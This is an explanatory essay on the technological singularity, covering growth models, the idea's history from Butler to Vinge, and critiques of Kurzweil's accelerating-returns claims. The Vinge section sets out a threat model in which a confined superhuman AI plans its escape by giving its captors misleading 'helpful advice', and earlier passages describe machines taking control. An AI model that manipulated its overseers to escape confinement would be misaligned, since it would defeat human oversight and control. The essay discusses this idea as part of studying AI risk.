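# Accelerating technological change and the technological singularity

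## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that past experience is no longer a reliable guide to what will happen next. In most accounts, machine intelligence drives this change, because once machines can do the work of the people who design machines, the speed of human thought no longer limits progress. Writers disagree about much else, including whether such a period is possible and whether it would last days or decades.

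The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied it to machine intelligence in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. The borrowed term has caused much confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings in use. One of them is the moment when change stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Sandberg also complained that many people think the word requires an infinite quantity, and so dismiss the subject as unphysical.

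### Loose, moderate and strict senses

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of "singularity", from the weakest claim to the strongest. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, with or without machine intelligence. The moderate sense, which Chalmers regarded as the core of the idea, is an intelligence explosion in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design still more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity at some date.

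Simple arithmetic leads to a singularity in the strict sense, even though the idea sounds absurd. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first round takes two years, the second takes one because the designer now thinks twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many rounds would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. After ten rounds, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as the first one and are about 2.6 times as intelligent, and all the remaining rounds together take about a day and a half.

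Chalmers pointed out that this example combines two explosions, one of speed and one of intelligence, and that either could happen without the other. Without the 10% gain in intelligence each round, the machines would only get faster. If speed did not double, every round would take two years, and intelligence would double about every fifteen years without becoming infinite at any date. So a singularity in the moderate sense does not by itself imply very rapid change. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out either explosion continuing indefinitely, but he argued that speed and intelligence might both go far beyond the human level first, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits.

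Chalmers used three grades of machine intelligence to describe how far an intelligence explosion goes. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is much narrower than the everyday use of the term. Other writers call this "human-level AI". His "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The intelligence explosion is the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers stipulated that this step would come within decades, although he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess.

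For simplicity, Chalmers openly assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared across all systems. The grades depend on this significant assumption, and a machine that beats every human at some tasks but fails at others has no obvious grade. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine without consciousness could still count as AI++.

The term "intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the case in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They call the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* applies the term to rapid and accelerating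 AI progress, whether or not capabilities reach infinity. Two researchers who expect the same future for AI could therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

The wider usage is the older one, since Good's argument involved no infinity. In that usage, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines, however high it goes. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that this term is also used inconsistently. Some definitions are so broad that almost any technology would qualify, because most technologies contribute to their own improvement, while others require machines to do all of the work.

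In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics mostly ignored these ideas, but that has changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic among its co-authors.

### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of machine intelligence, divided the field into three schools in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He grouped people by what they think will happen and why, and separated a core claim from a strong one for each school.

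The accelerating change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology helps produce more technology. Change therefore speeds up, and people who expect as much change in the future as they saw in their own past will expect too little. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology such as human-level AI will arrive.

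Vinge's school is named the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything humans have built. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could always predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

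The central idea of the intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

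Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Under the strong event horizon claim, this forecast is impossible because it requires guessing what a superior mind will do. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, it is far too slow because faster and smarter designers would have sped up the growth long before 2099. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, since predicting that an intelligence explosion ends in superintelligence is already a forecast about minds beyond our own.

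The differences also affect what counts as evidence. A chart of computer prices over fifty years is directly relevant to accelerating change, but it is little help in judging whether machines that design machines would set off a chain reaction. Sandberg judged that historical growth data probably cannot support or refute either the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon.

### The growth equation

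Much of the disagreement about speed comes down to one exponent. Let A be the level of some quantity, such as the stock of technology or the capability of AI systems. A simple model of growth that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how much A grows per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the returns parameter r sets how strongly the current level of A drives further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), from which the three regimes follow.

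- If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Growth continues, but more slowly than any exponential in the long run.
- If r equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.
- If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a finite-time singularity.

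The word "accelerating" can mislead because it can refer to either absolute or percentage gains, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) explained in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If r = 1/2 and A grows from 1 to 2 in five years, it gains about 1.34 over the next five. Growth has accelerated in absolute terms but slowed in percentage terms, from 100% to 67%. Exponential growth also accelerates only in absolute terms.

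Any r above 1 leads to infinity because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. An endless series of times that shrink in this way has a finite sum, just as the design rounds in Chalmers's example added up to four years. That sum can be large, so an exponent above 1 does not guarantee that anything dramatic happens soon. With r = 1.01 and a starting growth rate that would double A in about five years, A takes more than 700 years to become infinite.

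Some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. The table compares an exponential, 2^(t/5); a double exponential, 2^(2^(t/5) − 1); and a hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/10), where t is the time in years. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
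| 9 | 3.48 | 5.59 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.94 | 7.70 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |

The hyperbola is the growth equation with r = 2 and k = 0.1. Its first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and all the doublings together take ten. The double exponential doesn't fit any constant r. Its percentage growth rate doubles every five years, which makes it super-exponential, but its value is finite at every date. At year 2.5, the exponential is slightly ahead of the other two. It would be hard to tell the three curves apart using noisy data from the first five years.

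Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* defines a "Type I growth explosion" as one in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion as one that produces infinite output in finite time. The double exponential is Type I and the hyperbola is Type II. The distinction is easy to lose in popular writing, where "exponential" often just means very fast. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and a sceptic about the singularity, argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that neither exponential growth nor ordinary super-exponential growth yields a literal singularity.

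### What an infinity in a model means

Using a hyperbolic model does not require believing that technology will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, described singularities as mathematical idealisations that do not occur in reality but signal a change of regime. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, similarly took an infinity as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside a certain range of conditions, because a previously negligible factor becomes important.

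One such factor is delay. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back immediately, whereas innovations take time to develop and adopt. Suppose the quantity behind the hyperbola can add to itself only once a year, by the same rule (a tenth of its square). It reaches about 6 in year 10, when the continuous version is undefined, and about 16,000 by year 15. Growth is still enormous even though the delay prevents it from becoming infinite, which is why Roodman warned against taking comfort from the impossibility of the infinite result.

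Physical limits are another such factor, and they also apply to slower growth. Sandberg noted that even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on physical resources cannot stay exponential for ever. People still use exponential models within the range where they fit. Sandberg compared growth models that contain singularities to theories of gravity, which also contain them and remain useful away from them. He thought that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the ordinary past and present than on how it breaks down near the date when its values become infinite.

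The practical importance of the model depends on how long it holds before it breaks down. If the hyperbola in the table stops being accurate in year 6, the quantity has reached 2.5, barely more than the exponential's 2.3. If it holds until year 9.9, the quantity has grown a hundredfold. Determining which of these happens requires evidence beyond the equation, about what limits the process and whether r stays above 1. Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of the feedback to vary over time, in which case a self-sustaining acceleration can occur and still end as a spurt.

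### Pace of change and the fate of humans

Much of the interest in a singularity, and nearly all of the alarm, concerns what would happen to people, although the growth equation doesn't refer to them. Thorstad pointed out that advocates associate the same growth in machine intelligence with opposite outcomes. Every living human might continue as a digital copy if things go well, or machines might leave humanity extinct or irrelevant if things go badly.

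Claims about the singularity can be placed on two separate scales. The first is the pace and reach of change, from steady progress over generations to superintelligence within days of the first human-level machine. The second is the fate of humans. In the most moderate claims, people stay in charge and live somewhat differently. In stronger ones, they lose tasks, jobs or the power to decide, and in the most extreme, they cease to exist.

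A person can be extreme on one scale and moderate on the other. Someone might expect superintelligence within a year of AI+ but also expect human life to go on much as before, with better medicine and more leisure, because people had given the machines suitable values. Chalmers comes closer to the reverse. His timetable was cautious, allowing centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, but his list of possible dangers included human extinction.

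Machines could overtake humans in intelligence even without acceleration, a case Sandberg called "linear takeover". If human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence starts low but rises by the same amount every year, it eventually passes the human level. This steady rise might look sudden, because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

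## Where did the idea come from?

The earliest versions of the idea date from the 1860s, just after Darwin published his theory of evolution. In them, machines overtake people slowly, without a runaway process. A second idea, that history speeds up along a measurable curve, took clear form in the 1900s. The two ideas stayed largely separate until the 1960s, and the word "singularity" came to cover both only in the 1980s and 1990s.

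### Machines as successors

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, under a pen name. Butler compared the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship. He noted that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants and were acquiring the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He inferred that people were creating their own successors and would "in the course of ages" become the inferior race.

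Butler thought machines were selected for their usefulness to humans, much as animals are shaped by natural selection. He concluded that machines would come to rule humans, even though selection for usefulness would seem to produce better servants, because humans also depended on machines. More people every day spent their lives tending or improving them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

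Butler expected people to survive but lose the power to decide. Machines would still need people to feed, repair and breed them, so they would treat humans much as humans treat horses and dogs, and people would probably be better off than before. This prediction depends on the machines needing human help, and Butler admitted that they might eventually reproduce without it.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticize it. In another letter, published in 1865, he described machines as extensions of the human body instead of a competing species. He returned to the darker view in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he argued that no machine needs to copy itself, because groups of machines already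 produce other machines.

The American botanist Asa Gray had already compared technology with evolution in 1860, when he used the gradual improvement of boats to explain natural selection. Butler extended the comparison into the future and asked what would become of people. Around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine that learned from experience and might make others like itself, though his paper was not published until 1994. In 1879, the novelist George Eliot imagined unconscious machines taking over first unskilled work and then intellectual work, until humans died out.

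Butler came close to the second line of thought when he remarked on the pace of mechanical progress. But in his account, people design the machines, so smarter machines do not speed up the arrival of still smarter ones. He also gave no rate of progress and no date.

### History as a curve

The American historian Henry Adams used coal output as a measure of progress in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He estimated that output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough.

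Adams had no statistics for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said that the exact figure mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. But the figure affects the shape of the curve. Growth with a fixed ten-year doubling time is exponential. It is super-exponential only if doubling times were longer in the past, and Adams was guessing at those earlier times.

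Adams nevertheless predicted that Americans of the year 2000 would control unlimited power and think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", so nobody in 1900 could usefully plan their education. This resembles the later claim that prediction fails beyond a singularity, except that the unimaginable minds are human. Earlier philosophers such as Turgot and Comte had divided history into stages. Adams tried to measure history in numbers and extend them to a point where the trend could not continue.

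He went further in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which he finished in January 1909. Adams supposed that human thought passes through distinct phases, changing abruptly from one to the next as ice turns into water and water into steam. Each phase lasts the square root of the number of years the previous one took.

| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
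| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025 instead.

These dates are worthless as forecasts, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. It is also three centuries, whose square root is about 1.73 centuries, or 173 years. The rule doesn't produce a finite-time singularity either. Repeated square roots approach 1, so every further phase would last slightly more than a year, and the phases would never converge on a date. Adams stopped the series at 1921 only because he could conceive of nothing beyond pure thought.

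Adams described the exercise as guessing for amusement and left the outcome open. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from water to steam. Neither outcome involves machines taking over from humans.

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

The successor idea returned in a more technical form after the first electronic computers were built. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they would soon outstrip human intelligence. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, which he cited.

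Butler had argued from an analogy with living things, while Turing gave brief reasons why a learning machine in particular might surpass humans. Those reasons do not by themselves show that a more intelligent machine would want control or be able to get it. Turing also made no claim that history was accelerating.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, a memorial article about the mathematician. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

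Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Ulam paraphrased the conversation without dating it and did not make clear which of the two men introduced the term. Nothing in the sentence concerns machine intelligence, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata in his last years. Ulam also gave a reason to be cautious about von Neumann's predictions. Von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were mostly right, but he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, and it did not come.

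I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, connected the two lines of thought in 1965. His paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", appeared in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Much of it deals with how such a machine might store and recall meaning. It also contains a short argument for an intelligence explosion, based on the point that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good attributed the acceleration to the machines that would succeed us, whereas Butler's letter had attributed the progress of machines to people, and Adams's chapters had attributed all progress to human thought.

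### Vinge's case for the singularity

Vinge, who gave the combined idea its present name, was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short article in *Omni* magazine from January 1983 as his first published piece on the subject. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a passage in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist, because this meant that nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future.

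Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that accelerating technological progress would probably lead to the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, in his view, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

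Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network could wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve natural human intellect.

He was also confident because there were several routes and only one had to succeed. But the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they would tend to fail together. He based his dates on steady progress in hardware too, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

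Vinge considered how the forecast might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge expected very powerful machines but no runaway progress. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work.

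Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban merely ensures that someone else gets the technology first. He thought this would remain true even if every government understood and feared the threat.

Vinge's argument against restraint has a gap, because he also held that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would see little advantage in building one first. The argument is stronger when applied to individual improvements. Each one before the superhuman machine benefits whoever makes it, and nobody may know which improvement will produce that machine. But Vinge discussed only laws and customs, and did not consider whether rival countries could enforce a joint agreement through inspections. His case is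 therefore much stronger against restraint by one country than against restraint by all of them.

Vinge also doubted the two safety measures he examined. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose captors thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner could fit ten years' worth of planning into about five minutes of the captors' time, and Vinge expected the prisoner eventually to come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. The other measure was to build rules into the machine's mind. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer a more dangerous version.

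These difficulties help explain Vinge's interest in what he called intelligence amplification, which covers the second and third routes. He thought it was probably much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. It was also under way without anyone noticing. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better tools for group work, and research on direct links between nerves and electronics. He considered the internet the fastest-moving project of this kind.

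Amplification also offered the outcome Vinge most wanted, in which humans become their own successors. He had hoped to show that it was safer too, but he ended up unsure. Enhancing a few individuals could create a sinister elite. Enhanced humans would also keep the aggressive instincts they evolved with, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Even if amplification succeeded, a person who lived and grew for thousands of years might have little fellow feeling for the person they had once been.

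### Can anyone see past a singularity?

In the 1993 paper, Vinge based his doubts about prediction on a comparison of how animals and humans solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, which is thousands of times faster for many problems. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far removed from the human past as humans are from lower animals. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after such minds appeared. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in an Elon University collection of predictions, he went further and said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

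That cannot be literally right if his warnings are to mean anything. In the same 1993 paper, he wrote that progress would be faster, that the human era would end, that humanity might become extinct, and that superhuman minds would probably copy and merge parts of themselves. If nothing could be foreseen, the opposite of each statement would be just as credible. Vinge also compared the singularity to an avalanche whose starting conditions people can still influence, but people have no reason to choose those conditions carefully unless they can expect some choices to turn out better than others.

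The best reply is that people can know something about the limits and the stakes without knowing the details. Someone who could not predict the moves of Deep Blue, the chess computer in Yudkowsky's example, could still predict that it would win. Physical laws would also continue to apply. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to his idea, pointed out that whoever passes through a singularity still won't be able to travel faster than light. Most importantly, warning of a risk takes less foresight than forecasting an outcome, because a risk only has to be possible. If people create minds more capable than their own and cannot tell what those minds will do, they cannot rule out disaster. Vinge's wording partly fits this reading, since he called extinction "one possibility".

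The reply defends the warning but weakens the rest of the argument. The chess example works because everyone knows that Deep Blue plays to win, but nobody knows what a superhuman mind would want. That ignorance also leaves good outcomes open, so it cannot show that bad ones are likely. Vinge's flat prediction that the human era would end therefore has to rest on his arguments about competition and control, which depend on how people and machines behave before the singularity.

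Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind suggests a more moderate claim, that prediction gets worse as minds become less like ours, with no single point beyond which nothing can be predicted. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, and Vinge felt able to predict that it would escape confinement. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs from ours in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and running a dog's mind faster for a thousand years might never produce a human insight.

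### From science fiction to AI companies

Science fiction writers took up the singularity both as a subject and as a problem in how to write fiction. Broderick (2012) names Vinge, Michael Swanwick, Iain M. Banks and Charles Stross among its pioneers in the genre, and observes that in their work it usually begins with artificial intelligence. Vinge's other routes to the singularity had become less prominent.

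The Extropians, a movement that formed around the Californian magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s, also took up the idea. They hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and debated the singularity at length on their mailing list during the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took part. Some enthusiasts called themselves Singularitarians, meaning they considered the singularity desirable and wanted to help bring it about.

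In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with that aim. He soon concluded that a superhuman machine would be dangerous unless its designers found a way to give it suitable goals, and the institute turned from hastening such a machine to making it safe. Kurzweil's book enlarged the audience for the idea of a singularity, and from 2006 the institute's annual Singularity Summit brought enthusiasts together with scientists and investors. In 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

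Academic philosophers came to the idea in a similar way. In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg also worked. He published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper after being invited to speak at the 2009 summit.

The AI companies have direct links to the same circle. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 summit, where they sought out the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first backers. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. In 2025 he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity".

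## Is there a law of accelerating returns?

The law of accelerating returns is Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology improves exponentially because each generation of technology helps people build the next. He introduced it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), set it out in a long essay in 2001, and defended it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Like Henry Adams a century earlier, Kurzweil believes history follows a curve that people can extend into the future.

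Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepted that every method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the method nears its limits. When a method stalls, researchers have more reason to look for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve. He argued that a chain of S-curves can add up to exponential growth even if no single technology improves for ever. The products of each stage also speed up the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better chips.

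Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would produce roughly 14,800 years of progress at the year-2000 pace. His own figure was 20,000 years because he thought the doubling time was itself shrinking. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, places this acceleration in a history of six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe.

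Progress in general has no agreed unit, so the case for the law depends on things people can measure or count. Kurzweil relied mainly on the cost of computing and the dates of major events.

### A century of cheaper computing

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but the improvement began long before them and continued through every change of hardware. This is the strongest evidence for his claim about chains of S-curves. The growth also appeared faster than exponential, because the doubling time kept falling.

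The doubling time has since risen again. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) of the research organisation Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that now does much of the world's AI computing.

| Period | Time for computing speed per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Around 2000 | 1 year |
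| 2006–2021 (graphics processors) | about 2.5 years |

More recent products show no return to the earlier pace. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, can do about 105 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second, or 52 trillion per $1,000. The RTX 4090, launched in October 2022 at $1,599, could do almost exactly as many per dollar. Two cards are a small sample, and launch prices depend on demand as well as technology.

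The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data gives about 50,000 trillion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2025. Adjusting for inflation nearly doubles the 5090's figure, but the formula is still about 500 times too high. A fairer comparison would count the cruder calculations that neural networks can use, since Kurzweil assumed calculations of this kind after 2000. The 5090 does 4-bit calculations about 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones, which reduces the gap to about 30 times. On that measure, the card reaches the level the formula gives for 2020.

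Computing has therefore continued to get cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, but the super-exponential trend has not continued. Being five years late is a modest error on a curve this steep, but the gap will keep growing if price-performance doubles every two or three years while the formula predicts a doubling in less than one.

It is also unclear whether a new paradigm has arrived. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to become the next paradigm. Graphics processors owe much of their advantage to doing many simple calculations at once, but they are still silicon integrated circuits. If any change that keeps the trend going counts as a new paradigm, the rule that a new paradigm always arrives is true by definition while the trend lasts, and gives no independent reason to expect the trend to continue.

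### Two routes to a double exponential

In 2001, Kurzweil proposed a model of why computing might improve faster than exponentially. He assumed that computer power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total computing power in use. If spending on computers is constant, computer power grows exponentially. Kurzweil then assumed that spending also grows exponentially, which makes the percentage growth rate of knowledge rise exponentially, so computer power follows a double exponential. The solution he printed doesn't match these assumptions, because it simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.

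In this model, the extra acceleration comes from spending and stops if spending levels off. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy for ever. The slower doublings since 2001 also fit the model poorly, because the world has spent more on computing in that time, which should have made the doublings faster.

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil suggested a different equation that doesn't depend on outside spending:

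dA/dt = kA log A

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives an example of how this could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers working to improve AI. If each researcher's output didn't depend on how many others there were, progress would be proportional to A and growth would be exponential. But each researcher may benefit slightly from the others' work, so their individual output rises with log A. Total progress is then proportional to A times log A.

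To see why this produces a double exponential, divide both sides by A. The percentage growth rate is k log A. But the percentage growth rate of A is also the rate at which its natural logarithm rises. So if u = ln A,

du/dt = ku, which gives u = u₀e^(kt)

The logarithm of A grows exponentially, and A itself grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Kurzweil preferred this equation to one with a returns parameter above 1 because it avoids an infinity. As Ord documents, Kurzweil wrote that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. The singularity's best-known advocate therefore considers it implausible in the strict mathematical sense. Ord also pointed out that growth could easily drop out of the narrow range this equation requires if researchers duplicate one another's work or new ideas become harder to find.

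### The milestone plot

Kurzweil also argued that acceleration began billions of years before computers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows the time from each event to the present, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step represents a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals between events get shorter toward the present.

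A line like this can appear without any acceleration. Suppose someone lists important events in their life from ten years ago, three years ago, one year ago, four months ago, one month ago and ten days ago. The intervals between them are seven years, two years, eight months, three months and 20 days. Each is roughly 70% of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points form a nearly straight line. This can happen just because the person remembers recent events in more detail.

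The axes make this more likely. An event's successor must also lie in the past, so the interval between the two cannot exceed the time from the earlier event to the present. This rules out every point above a diagonal line. If the list thins out steadily towards the distant past, the points will stay fairly close to that line. Kurzweil combined lists from many sources, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste. But it does not remove a bias shared by all the authors, who looked back from about the same date.

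Counting innovations differently can even reverse the result. The physicist Jonathan Huebner compared the number of innovations with the size of the population and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, according to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Dividing by population gives innovations per person, which can fall in a growing population even as the total rises.

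The blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line and found that the intervals shrank to nothing at about the present day. This would happen whenever someone drew the plot, because its horizontal axis measures time back from the present. The writer Kevin Kelly discussed the problem in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his website, The Technium.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said his own plot was meant to show only that change had accelerated. The plot therefore does not support any date for the singularity. It is weak evidence even for acceleration, because choosing which events to include can produce the same pattern. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since the fossil record shows life remained microscopic for most of its history. Measuring acceleration requires quantities that people have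 estimated consistently over long periods, such as population and output.

### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, compiled much of the milestone data that Kurzweil used, but he argues, against Kurzweil, that change as a whole follows a single S-curve and is now at about its fastest.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, revisited 28 milestones he had assembled in 2002. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to the interval that follows, so a milestone followed by a gap of ten years adds ten times as much as one followed by a gap of a hundred. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve (an S-curve) to these values,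 and used both to forecast future milestones.

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

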